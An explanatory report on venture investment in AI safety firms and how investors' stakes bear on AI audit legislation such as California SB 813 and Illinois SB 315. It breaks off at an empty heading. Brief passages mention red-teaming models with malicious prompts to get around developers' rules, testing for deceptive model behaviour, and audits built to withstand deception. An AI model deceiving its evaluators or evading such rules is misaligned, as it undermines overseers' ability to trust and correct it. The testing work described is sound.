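# Venture capital in AI safety companies and the incentives behind policy advocacy

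## AI safety companies and the investors behind them

AI safety companies sell products or services meant to find or reduce risks from AI systems, such as testing, auditing, monitoring and insurance. Venture capital firms own parts of many of these companies, and some of the investors also advise lawmakers on how to regulate AI. Suppose an investor owns a tenth of a firm that audits AI models and speaks in favour of a bill that would make such audits compulsory. The investor may know more about auditing than almost anyone, and the bill may well be a good one. But if it passes, companies that could otherwise do without an audit will have to buy one, and the investor will gain a tenth of any resulting increase in the firm's value. Lawmakers have to decide how much weight to give the testimony.

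The investor in this example has a conflict of interest, which means that someone's private interest could influence a judgement that others rely on. The conflict exists even if the interest doesn't affect the testimony. Regulatory capture is a much stronger charge, that an interested group has acted to make regulation serve it instead of the public. Proving capture requires evidence of what the group did and who benefited from the resulting rule, which a list of shareholdings doesn't provide.

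### What the companies sell

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. Alice, an Israeli firm formerly named ActiveFence, does this for the AI developers Anthropic, Google and Cohere. According to Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*, its researchers attack a model before release with malicious prompts and simulated tasks to find ways around the developer's rules. After release, businesses that use the model run more simulated attacks to find data leaks and breaches of their own policies. Alice raised $140 million in August 2026 in a round led by the investment firm Apax Digital, and Alice (2026) reported annual recurring revenue of close to $100 million.

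Evaluations are tests that measure what a model can do, or tends to do, under known conditions. The biggest 2026 funding round in this category went to LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. It raised $150 million, according to *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?*, an article by New Market Pitch, a firm that sells market research. A ranking by popular vote may not be a safety product at all. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, fits that description better. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, citing fast-growing demand for its work (Apollo Research, 2026). A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

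Monitoring products watch AI systems while they run. Many now focus on agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own with access to a company's data and software. Geordie AI, a London start-up with a security and governance platform for agents, raised $30 million in May 2026. Fortune (2026) calculated from British company filings that the deal valued the company at about $180 million.

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally, and its tools let engineers inspect and alter the internal processes behind a model's behaviour. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a $150 million funding round at a $1.25 billion valuation. Goodfire sells a platform for shaping and monitoring models, and it also works with the Mayo Clinic and others to extract scientific findings from models trained on biological data. A good part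 of its business would continue regardless of what lawmakers decided about audits.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, combines insurance with its own standard for AI agents. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) reports that the company tests agents against this standard, AIUC-1, and bases the price and availability of liability cover on the results. Its customers are businesses that make or buy agents. The CODEW's newsletter *Startup Funding Watch* (2026) reported in September that AIUC had raised a further $40 million. AIUC has a reason to pass applicants because it sells policies to those who pass, but to the extent that it bears the losses when an agent fails, it also has a reason to be strict. Harbor, a smaller San Francisco firm, raised $10 million in October 2026 for a related plan. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading*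 (2026) describes a Harbor product that monitors a company's agents and blocks harmful actions, and reports that Harbor covers the remaining risk with its own money.

AI safety companies earn their money from AI developers, who want to find faults before release, and from ordinary companies that want to use AI without a disaster. The venture firm Madrona cited demand from both groups as its reason for backing Gray Swan, a red-teaming and monitoring company. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* says that corporate security chiefs and the leading AI developers independently recommended Gray Swan. The company still has few customers, however. Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, reports a little over 20 across the two groups and lists tightening regulation among the factors raising the cost of unsecured AI.

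Totals for the whole field are unreliable because they depend on which deals are counted. New Market Pitch counts about $626 million of investment in AI safety companies in 2025 and $439 million in the first five months of 2026. The 2026 figure comes from only nine deals, and LMArena and Goodfire account for $300 million of it. It omits the $30 million raised by Geordie and the $40 million raised by Gray Swan, both of which became public on 28 May. Excluding LMArena and adding those two would lower the total to about $359 million. The increase from 2025 is still clear enough, since New Market Pitch found only $96 million in the same months of that year, but anyone who quotes a total should also state what it includes.

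### How a venture fund earns its money

Most of the money in a venture fund comes from pension funds, endowments, companies and wealthy individuals (the limited partners), who commit it for about ten years. A small management firm (the general partner) invests it in young companies in exchange for shares. The firm usually collects an annual fee of around 2% of the fund, but it can earn more from carried interest, a share of the fund's profits that is often about a fifth. Neither the firm nor the limited partners receive that profit until an exit, which normally means that a bigger company buys the start-up or the start-up lists its shares on a stock exchange.

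Most start-ups fail or return little, so a venture fund depends on a few very large successes. Suppose a $50 million fund puts $2 million into each of 25 companies and owns 6% of each after later investors have diluted its holdings. Fifteen fail, and nine return $3 million each, for a total of $27 million. If a buyer pays $300 million for the last company, the fund receives $18 million, bringing total proceeds to $45 million. The limited partners lose money and the managers earn no carried interest. If the buyer pays $1.5 billion, the fund receives $90 million, total proceeds reach $117 million, and the managers take a fifth of the $67 million profit, or $13.4 million.

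The size of the market decides between the two prices. Suppose buyers pay ten times annual revenue for a firm that holds a fifth of its market. To be worth $1.5 billion, the firm needs $150 million in revenue, which requires a market of $750 million a year. In a market of $150 million a year, an equally good firm with the same share is worth $300 million, and it would need every customer in the market to reach the higher price. Good management cannot do much about that, which is why venture investors care so much about how large a market will become, and why Juniper Ventures, a fund that invests in AI assurance, had reason to publish its own forecast. A law that requires companies to buy a service can enlarge the market quickly. Timing also matters, because a fund with a ten-year life gains little from a law that comes in year twelve.

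Goodfire's history gives an idea of how much money is at stake. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, lists Juniper among the investors in the company's first round, in August 2024. Less than eighteen months later, Goodfire was valued at $1.25 billion, which made each 1% of the company worth $12.5 million on paper. A company and a few investors negotiate a private valuation, and outsiders may not agree on what it was. For Alice's August round, Dina found published figures ranging from $700 million to nearly $1 billion, a gap about twice the size of the round.

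### Who invests, and why

Four funds come up repeatedly in discussions of AI safety investing. Juniper, in San Francisco, has the narrowest focus. It started its first fund in 2024 and invests only in AI assurance, the business of measuring and reporting whether an AI system is as safe, secure and reliable as its maker claims. If that market stays small, Juniper has no other investments to offset the loss. The Safe AI Fund belongs to Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and backs young companies across safety and security. According to Chris_Leong in *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship*, Halcyon is both a nonprofit and a venture fund, and makes grants alongside its investments. Lionheart Ventures also invests in mental health technology and holds shares in Anthropic, so a strict audit law could bring customers to one of its companies while raising costs for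 another.

People who run such funds, like founders, often worried about AI risk before they had any money in it. Upstarts Media notes that AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, was a founding board member of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Their policy views may therefore be the reason for their investments, rather than the result. But sincere managers still owe their limited partners a return. Fifth Era's *Meet Our AI Partners* offers clients a stake in eight AI funds, including Halcyon and Lionheart, as a way to diversify and gain access to promising start-ups. Clients who invest for those reasons may have no view on AI safety.

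The funds' holdings also overlap. Ralston's fund and Halcyon both own part of AIUC. Ralston's fund, Halcyon and Lionheart all own shares in Lucid Computing, which makes technology to prove where in the world an AI computation is running. If all three supported a rule requiring such proof, a lawmaker might count three independent endorsements, even though all three funds own shares in the same company.

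In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston argues that safety companies must become profitable and lasting businesses, because neither philanthropy nor regulation alone can spread safety widely enough. The model is cybersecurity, which Ralston describes as a $300 billion industry that made the internet economy possible by giving people reason to trust it. Investors who back safety start-ups, in this account, "are chasing returns", and the public benefits as a side effect. Ralston also uses air travel as an example of safety creating trust, but it supports the case for regulation at least as well. Commercial incentives alone did not make flying safe. Governments certify aircraft, license pilots and investigate crashes, and much of the demand for aviation safety exists because the law requires it.

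Ralston does accept that markets alone are unlikely to deal with the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems (AI whose goals depart from what people intend) and permanent authoritarian rule through surveillance. For those, Ralston calls for public investment, international cooperation and sustained research. This concession makes the rest of the essay more credible, because Ralston raises money on the promise that safety can be profitable. The limit matters for policy because companies will build what customers pay for, and customers pay to avoid leaks, lawsuits and embarrassment. An auditing industry could grow large and profitable while doing little about the risks that Ralston considers worst.

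General venture firms invest in AI safety companies only because they expect to make money. They also supply much of the capital. B Capital, for example, led Goodfire's 2026 round, and Balderton Capital led Geordie's. An audit law would usually matter less to these firms than to Juniper, because safety companies make up a small part of their portfolios and some of their other companies might have to pay for the audits.

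Philanthropic money can take the form of grants or investments. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant, and a grant-maker owns no shares and gains nothing when the recipient's value rises. It may still favour a policy out of conviction or concern for its reputation, but that is not a financial interest. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing funder of work on AI risk, invests through Metaplanet, which aims for outsized returns "for the benefit of humankind". In November 2026 it joined a small $2.2 million round for Sequent, a London start-up whose software searches for mathematical proofs that code obeys its safety rules. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, also identifies Tallinn as the lead investor in an early Anthropic round. A stake of that kind is a financial interest, whatever its owner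 plans to do with the proceeds.

Companies already in the assurance business may invest for reasons that have little to do with investment returns. DNV, a Norwegian certification body with a long record in shipping and energy, committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund in 2026, after the two had worked together for six months on AI safety and industrial governance. DNV described the commitment as part of a wider plan to invest in AI assurance. The fund's first three investments included Apollo Research. Even if the fund did very well, a $2.5 million stake would hardly change DNV's finances. A large new market for certifying AI systems could, because DNV could sell its own services there and would already know the promising start-ups. DNV's main business therefore matters more than its Juniper investment when weighing its views on AI rules.

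Other trade investors have closer business ties to the companies they invest in. The security company SentinelOne, which reportedly took part in Alice's round, sells to the same customers as Alice. Anthropic invested in an earlier round for Goodfire, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. This raises the opposite concern about compulsory audits, because a developer that owns part of a safety company might one day have its own models examined by that company or with its tools. The public would then need to know whether the examiner was free to report bad results about a shareholder.

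## Tracing the financial interests behind a policy position

Tracing a financial interest takes four steps. A researcher first lists everyone who drafted, sponsored or supported the proposal. The second step is to find out who employs and funds them, what shares and board seats they hold, and who their customers are. If an investor turns up, the researcher then checks what else it owns. The last step is to date each link and compare it with the date of the advocacy. Public records help with every step, but each record has gaps, and most mistakes come from guessing what is missing.

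California's Senate Bill 813 is a useful example because it could bring business to companies that audit AI, while its sponsor, a San Francisco nonprofit called Fathom, says it takes no corporate money. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2026 together with AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations (IVOs) as qualified to assess AI systems, but does not require anyone to hire one.

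### Who backed the bill

Before a hearing on a California bill, committee staff write an analysis that names the sponsor and lists the organisations with a registered position. In the state legislature, a sponsor is an outside group that proposes a bill or helps to write it. The legislator who introduces the bill is its author, who for SB 813 is Senator Jerry McNerney. Because supporters and opponents can change as a bill changes, the table combines the lists in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

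| Date | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Fathom (sponsor); 21 individuals | Business groups: TechNet; Chamber of Progress; California Chamber of Commerce. Others: Tech Equity Action; Consumer Attorneys of California; Children's Advocacy Institute; California Initiative for Technology & Democracy |
| January 2026 | Fathom (sponsor); 21 individuals | The same seven, plus the Abundance Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation |
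| July 2026 | Fathom (sponsor); Alliance for Secure AI; Children Now; Eticas; Little Hoover Commission; Meridian Governance; Mothers Against Media Addiction; Oakland Privacy; Omidyar Network; Transparency Coalition.ai; 4 academics. If amended: Encode; Secure AI Project | TechNet; Valley Industry and Commerce Association. Unless amended: California Chamber of Commerce |

Eticas is the only supporter on the three lists whose business is auditing AI. The only investor is Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic firm, which has both made grants and bought shares in companies. Juniper, the Safe AI Fund, Halcyon and Lionheart are absent from all three lists, as are Alice, Apollo Research, Goodfire, AIUC and Gray Swan.

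Neither Senate analysis names the 21 individuals, so a reader who wanted to check their shareholdings or consulting work would have to identify them some other way. A trade association's entry in the lists doesn't show which of its members asked for the position. The lists also omit organizations that took a position late. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, another trade association, opposed both bills, and that OpenAI announced its support for them on the day Newsom signed.

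Lobbying registers cover some of the people who never appear in a bill analysis. In California, an organisation that pays lobbyists files quarterly reports that name the bills they worked on and give total spending for the quarter, but not the amount spent on each bill. Federal lobbyists similarly register their clients and file regular reports on their work and political contributions. The Government Accountability Office's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* summarises the rules. Bloomberg Government, which has analysed the federal reports since 2016, notes that they show clients, issues, agencies and pay but capture only part of the lobbying business. Federal law doesn't count someone as a lobbyist if they spend less than a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying. The forms also don't cover shareholdings. A fund manager who owns part of an auditing firm can advise a senator informally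 without appearing in either register.

Fathom's federal lobbying appears to be small. An unofficial copy of the lobbying data at congress.wiki shows $20,000 over two quarterly filings, all through the lobbying firm Aquia Group. The same page wrongly describes Fathom as a technology company, which is a good reason to check the original forms. Fathom has also publicly welcomed the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would license competing organisations to verify the most advanced models.

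### Where a nonprofit's money comes from

An American charity's annual tax return, Form 990, shows its income by type, the larger grants it made, and the names and pay of its directors. The public version normally omits donors' names. Private foundations have to list the grants they make, so a foundation's own return sometimes identifies it as a donor. This method fails when money passes through a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity from which the donor recommends grants, because the return then shows only the charity that holds the account.

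Fathom's *Approach* states that Fathom is funded by philanthropists and accepts no donations from corporations, including frontier labs. Fathom (2024) announced $25 million in funding at its launch in July 2024. According to Cause IQ's *Fathom Ai*, which reproduces figures from Fathom's tax return for that year, contributions made up $12,127,300 of its $12,128,490 in revenue, and it had no income from services, investments or dividends. These figures are consistent with Fathom's account of its funding, but they don't identify the donors.

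Start-ups rarely pay dividends, so Fathom could report zero on that line and still own shares in one. But none of the funding announcements discussed so far names Fathom as an investor, and its return shows no sales to AI safety companies or anyone else. The record therefore contains no evidence that Fathom has a commercial stake in an AI safety company.

Fathom's donors are harder to judge. The contributions line on its tax return doesn't separate people from companies, and a rule against corporate donations wouldn't exclude a personal gift from a philanthropist who owns shares in an AI developer or a safety start-up. Some nonprofits name their donors. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its date, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving (the former Open Philanthropy) in October 2026. Fathom's tax return and funding statement include no comparable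 list, so readers can't tell from them whether any of its donors would profit from SB 813.

According to Fathom's return for 2024, any lobbying goes through a second organisation, Meridian Governance, Inc., and none took place that year. Meridian is a 501(c)(6) business league, so it may take money from companies and faces fewer limits on lobbying than a charity does. Fathom's statement about corporate donations doesn't mention Meridian. A search of California's register for spending on SB 813 therefore needs to cover both names, and a count of the bill's supporters needs to allow for Meridian appearing in the July 2026 list as if it were a separate endorsement.

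The bill's early history gives a stronger reason for scrutiny. The April 2025 version gave AI products a defence against lawsuits if they were certified by "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", or MROs, the forerunners of IVOs. The Senate Judiciary Committee described Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO". Fathom had estimated that only a handful of bodies, including itself, would qualify. A coalition of opponents doubted that anyone except the sponsor could meet the requirements.

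In the spring of 2025, Fathom was advocating for a bill that might have let it sell certificates. A nonprofit has no shareholders to profit from the fees, but it can use them to pay for salaries and growth. The fees would therefore have given Fathom a financial interest in the bill that its tax return for 2024 couldn't show. McNerney agreed to amendments that would have required MROs to report on their donors, directors and certification revenue.

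The two analyses from 2026 describe Fathom only as the sponsor and don't repeat the ambition, but that doesn't prove Fathom has given it up. The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* reproduces, allows an IVO to charge market rates to the companies it assesses and requires it to report changes in funding that bear on its independence. Fathom's interest will be plain if it applies to become an IVO, but the 2025 remark will matter much less if it doesn't.

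Fathom also works closely with companies that would be obvious candidates. Fathom's *Partnerships* lists Eticas and BABL AI, which audit AI systems, and Armilla AI, which sells AI insurance and testing. Fathom's staff list includes a vice president of AI assurance provider services and a director of member services. Those titles suggest that assurance firms are, or may become, members or clients, but they don't establish that any of these firms pay Fathom. Fathom's tax returns for later years should help clarify this, because it has to report service fees and membership dues as revenue.

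### Why private ownership is hard to see

It is useful to know who owns a company such as Eticas, but public records often contain only part of this information. Most American states, including Delaware, where many start-ups incorporate, don't require private companies to publish their shareholders' names. A company that sells shares privately usually files a short notice called Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The form names the directors and executives and lists the amount sold and the number of investors, but it omits the investors' names and the price per share.

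Funding announcements name some investors, but the company chooses which ones to mention and seldom gives percentages. Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*, an entry in a database of funding rounds, links Halcyon to a $4.2 million round for the start-up Asymmetric Security in January 2026 but does not give the size of Halcyon's own contribution. Even an accurate percentage goes out of date at the next round, when new shares dilute the old ones, and employees' share options may not appear anywhere. Ownership is easier to trace in Britain, where companies file public details of their shares and shareholders. Fortune used these filings to estimate the value of Geordie.

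Officials have to disclose more than advocates do. California's legislators and many state employees report their investments each year on Form 700, which gives values in broad ranges. One range runs from $100,001 to $1 million, so a $150,000 holding looks the same as a $900,000 one. A fund manager who testifies for a bill, or an academic who helps draft it, doesn't file the form unless they also hold a public post that requires it. Evidence of their investments has to come from biographies, company websites and their own statements.

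### Following investors to their other holdings

An investor's interest in a bill may lie in a company that took no part in the debate. If Omidyar Network's support for SB 813 raised this question, a researcher could list its holdings and check whether any of them sells AI assurance. Most venture funds name some of their companies on their websites, but they may leave out recent or unsuccessful investments. Fund managers' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission give a fund's size without listing its start-ups.

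This step can go wrong with Halcyon, whose nonprofit and venture fund have different relationships with the organisations they support. Granted AI, a directory of grants, lists Fathom alongside Goodfire in the venture fund's portfolio, which could easily mislead a reader into thinking Halcyon owns part of Fathom. Fathom is a charity and has no shares to sell, so if the entry reflects a real link, it is probably a grant or help in getting started.

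Any grant from Halcyon's nonprofit to Fathom in 2024 would also have been small. Grantable's *Halcyon Futures Inc* reports that the nonprofit made three grants that year, totaling $185,000. The full amount would have been about 1.5% of the contributions Fathom received that year.

Donating to the same nonprofit can similarly be mistaken for sharing a financial interest. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier models, had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026. AllMind AI's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* lists Fathom, Halcyon, Coefficient Giving and AIUC among the donors. Since Halcyon also owns part of AIUC, a diagram of these links would connect Fathom to both Halcyon and AIUC. But Fathom's donation to AVERI gave it no shares in AIUC, and it gains nothing when AIUC's value rises. The donations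 are evidence that these organisations want more auditing. AIUC may well have a commercial reason for wanting it, but donating to AVERI doesn't give Fathom the same reason.

Funding an organisation can give a company real influence over it without making the company its owner. The headline of Strom (2026), *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies*, equates a proposed regulator with the companies that want it, although the article describes the regulator as an outside nongovernmental organisation. Whether such a body could act against its funders depends on how much of its budget they supply, whether they can withdraw that money, and who appoints the board, none of which the headline addresses.

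### Putting dates on the links

The career of Dean Ball, a policy researcher, shows why dates matter. According to an October 2025 announcement by Fathom, Ball was a fellow there, went into government, and rejoined the fellowship after the federal AI Action Plan was published in July 2025. By this account, the government work fell between two periods at Fathom, but a diagram without dates would suggest that a Fathom fellow was working on federal AI policy. Whether Ball expected to return is a separate question about career prospects, and it needs different evidence from a claim about a current affiliation.

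Past affiliations also need careful interpretation. Fathom's president, Bri Treece, was previously chief operations officer of the Center for AI Safety, according to CSIS's *A Deep Dive Into IVOs with Fathom's Bri Treece*. AIUC's chief executive was a founding board member of the same centre. That connection may explain why the two hold similar views or know the same people, but it doesn't give Treece a financial stake in AIUC.

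Tax returns arrive too late to be of much use during a debate. Cause IQ posted Fathom's 2024 return on 6 February 2026, two weeks after staff completed the analysis for the Senate floor vote. The return covers a year in which Fathom did no lobbying and ends before the Senate's first hearing on the bill. It shows that Fathom had no service revenue in 2024, but not whether it had any during the campaign.

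Some links form only after a bill passes. Newsom later issued an executive order to speed up SB 813 and to convene experts on wider uses of independent verification. Fathom's *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI* reports both the order and the appointment of its senior adviser Gillian Hadfield to a group of AI experts in California. The appointment can't have motivated Fathom's support for the bill in 2025, but it matters for anyone weighing what the group recommends next.

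### How much each link is worth

Suppose a new rule adds $100 million to the value of an auditing firm. A founder or investor who directly owns 5% of the firm gains $5 million. A venture fund with the same 5% also gains $5 million, but only about $1 million of that can reach its managers as carried interest. A university endowment that supplied 1% of the fund's money gains roughly $40,000. The largest of these gains is more than 100 times the smallest, but a simple list of interests would give each one line.

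A sales contract depends less closely on the rule. A consultancy with a $200,000 contract from the auditing firm benefits only if the firm spends some of its new income on more consulting. A grant recipient gets the same $200,000 whether the bill passes or fails, but it may lose the next grant if it disagrees with the funder. For a nonprofit that depends on one donor, this can be a stronger pressure than a small shareholding.

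Career prospects are the hardest financial interest to measure. A legislative aide might hope for a well-paid job in a growing audit industry, but that hope would not appear in any register, and the link becomes visible only if the aide takes the job.

Among SB 813's registered supporters, Eticas has the clearest commercial interest, because the law promotes the service Eticas sells. The size of that interest is uncertain, since the law doesn't force anyone to buy the service. The lists and analyses show no commercial stake for the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, or for advocacy groups such as Children Now and Oakland Privacy.

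Opponents can have financial interests too. Consumer Attorneys of California represents lawyers who sue on behalf of injured people, and the 2025 version of the bill would have made such cases harder to win. The group argued that courts could already take good safety standards into account, and it may still have been right. By July 2026 the bill no longer shielded certified developers from lawsuits, and Consumer Attorneys was no longer listed as an opponent.

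Counting Fathom's links to people and organizations would make it look far more entangled than it appears to be from the money involved. Its website names 16 partners and 18 affiliates, but only a few of the partners are businesses that sell audits, testing or insurance for AI. Some of the links overlap, since the Center for Strategic and International Studies is a partner and two of the affiliates work there. None of the 34 links has a dollar amount attached. The largest grant Cause IQ lists is the $1 million Fathom gave to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2024, and none of the three analyses of SB 813 lists a registered position from Carnegie.

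## What an audit requirement is worth to an investor

An audit mandate legally requires a company to get a third-party audit, in which an outside organisation assesses its systems or practices. Illinois passed one in 2026, and auditors and their investors stand to gain from it. How much they gain depends on how many companies the law covers, how officials enforce it and who gets the work, so a mandate may produce few sales. A law can also raise the value of an AI safety company without requiring anyone to hire it.

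### The audit laws and bills of 2025 and 2026

Most of the American measures concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The table relies mainly on the legal texts: the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, GovBuddy's copy of SB 813, CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The entry for California's newest bill follows the summary in the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

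| Measure | Status | Who is covered | Who may audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; yearly audits from 1 January 2028 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations | A competent third party; neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Nobody has to hire an IVO | Auditors that the state designates as IVOs |
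| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Registered auditors |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted 2026; licensing bill expected in early 2027 | Nobody yet | A state commission is studying how to license auditors |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July 2026; in committee | Yearly audit: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending across three years. IVO assessment: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | A third party without financial ties; federally licensed IVOs for the largest developers |
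| California AB 1 (ASSURE Act) | Introduced 7 December 2026 | Developers spending over $100 million a year on frontier AI research | Embedded evaluators assigned by the state |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with duties starting in stages | Providers of certain high-risk systems | The provider itself or an outside body, depending on the system |

The Virginia dates come from the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The group also testified at hearings on the two California bills and suggests Virginia could become a good place for IVO start-ups.

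These measures call for different kinds of work. An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer's internal controls are sound and whether it has complied with the law, which requires it to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would hire an auditor each year to check that it follows its own safety plan. The very largest would also need an IVO to judge whether the plan and the protections are good enough. Accountants and lawyers could do much of the compliance checking. Judging whether protections work takes people who can test a model, so a red-teaming company has more to gain from the IVO assessments.

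The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action since the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors could then reintroduce it. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents a single national standard as one of the bill's main purposes.

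Federal law could also replace the state audits. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would block state laws on AI model development for three years. Auditors might not lose much, because the draft has its own audits. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, federally licensed IVOs would carry them out, and some in the industry have objected to an "aggressive auditing regime". *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the FRONTIER Act takes its core from that draft but would override state law on fewer matters. Illinois will let developers follow a federal rule instead of its own only if the federal rule requires audits at least about as strict.

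### How a rule turns into revenue

An audit requirement benefits investors in auditing companies most directly by making developers buy audits. An Illinois developer that meets the thresholds will have to hire an auditor every year, and repeat business is worth more to an investor than a single sale. The law bans any payment that depends on the audit's results but doesn't limit the price.

The penalties for skipping an audit are modest. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If an audit cost $2 million a year, a developer that missed its first two would owe at most $4 million in fines for skipping them, the same amount the audits would have cost. Bad publicity and a dispute with the attorney general would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

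Illinois may also increase demand for work outside the annual audit. Developers must publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and with each new model they must disclose how far outside evaluators took part. A developer could report that none did, but customers and journalists would notice if its rivals reported extensive outside testing. A company such as Apollo Research might gain more from the resulting pressure to use outside evaluators than from the audits.

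An audit requirement can cover many systems and still bring outside auditors little business. The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, for certain high-risk systems. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists this among the signs of a worldwide move towards verified compliance. But many providers can do the assessment themselves, so an investor who counted every high-risk system as a future sale would greatly overestimate the market.

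A rule can also raise a company's value by limiting who may sell. From 2029, nobody in California will be able to offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without being registered. A covered audit is one that examines the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. This does not include red-teaming that a developer orders for its own purposes, so the Transparency Coalition overstates the rule when it describes a ban on all unregistered AI audits.

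The registration fee might keep many competitors out, but the rest of the process shouldn't, since auditors only have to submit information and there is no examination. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the scheme, and the final law lets the state set fees that recover its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors shared $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. That would be a minor expense for a large accounting firm but a serious one for a start-up with a handful of staff.

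Accountants have a further advantage under AB 1405. The bill treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and audit reports if they follow their profession's existing standards, which they must do anyway, while a start-up has to build its own procedures. Even so, some specialist firms wanted the law. BABL AI reports that its chief executive, Shea Brown, testified for the bill and emphasised clear criteria for independence and professional conduct. Such criteria could make customers trust AI auditors in general, which would help BABL AI's business and quite possibly the public.

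A cap on the number of sellers is far more restrictive. Connecticut's pilot allows up to five IVOs. If five firms split the work equally, each would get a fifth of it, no matter how many other firms could have done it equally well.

The FRONTIER Act would require a licence and set no cap. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, which might be difficult for a company that earns most of its income from red-teaming for AI developers. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless the IVO showed that it had found the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. One bad assessment could therefore end the business, so a careful investor would pay less for the company.

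Conflict-of-interest rules prevent auditors from serving some customers. AB 1405 bars an auditor from evaluating systems or controls that it designed or operated for the same client, so a company that sells monitoring to a developer can't audit that monitoring. In Illinois, Goodfire couldn't audit Anthropic while Anthropic owned Goodfire shares. The Illinois clause refers only to the developer and the auditor, and doesn't clearly cover a venture fund that owns part of both.

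Standards offer a less visible advantage: because no assessment method is settled, a company gains a good deal if regulators adopt the one it already uses. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) observes that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. If a state required the highest level, for example, a company with the staff and tools for continuous verification could start selling at once, while its competitors would have to rebuild their service.

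SB 813 leaves this choice open. California's Government Operations Agency must consider standards from government bodies, professional organisations, AI auditors and AI developers, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An earlier version, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have had a new commission write both minimum standards and "advanced safety standards". The working groups are a good place to look for commercial influence through 2027, because a technical criterion chosen there could be worth more to one auditor than the law itself.

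Legal protection can create demand for audits even when no law requires them. Suppose a developer expects to lose $10 million a year in lawsuits, and a safety certificate would halve the losses. The developer would pay up to $5 million a year for the certificate. The 2025 version of SB 813 offered a defence of this kind. In the signed version, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant to a lawsuit over harm but doesn't decide it. The audit may even help the plaintiff. Cooley warns that reports could expose gaps between a company's policies and its practices, and the findings could become evidence in court.

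Government purchasing rules can affect companies far too small for the Illinois law to cover. StateScoop reports that California has tightened its oversight of AI vendors seeking state contracts. These vendors must address risks such as bias, civil rights violations and harmful content. They can do so without hiring an outside tester, but many will have to convince a purchasing official that their product is safe, and an independent report is a convenient way to do that.

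The ASSURE Act would change who chooses the assessor by having the state assign embedded evaluators to the largest developers. These evaluators are outside assessors with lasting access close to that of an employee. If California contracted with private firms for this work, those firms would gain a customer with strong reasons to want thorough results. If it hired its own staff, private auditors might gain nothing and lose some of their best people to the state. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, notes that the bill also lowers the threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the current level. The bill's general duties would therefore apply to more developers, but only those above the spending threshold would have evaluators.

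### A worked valuation

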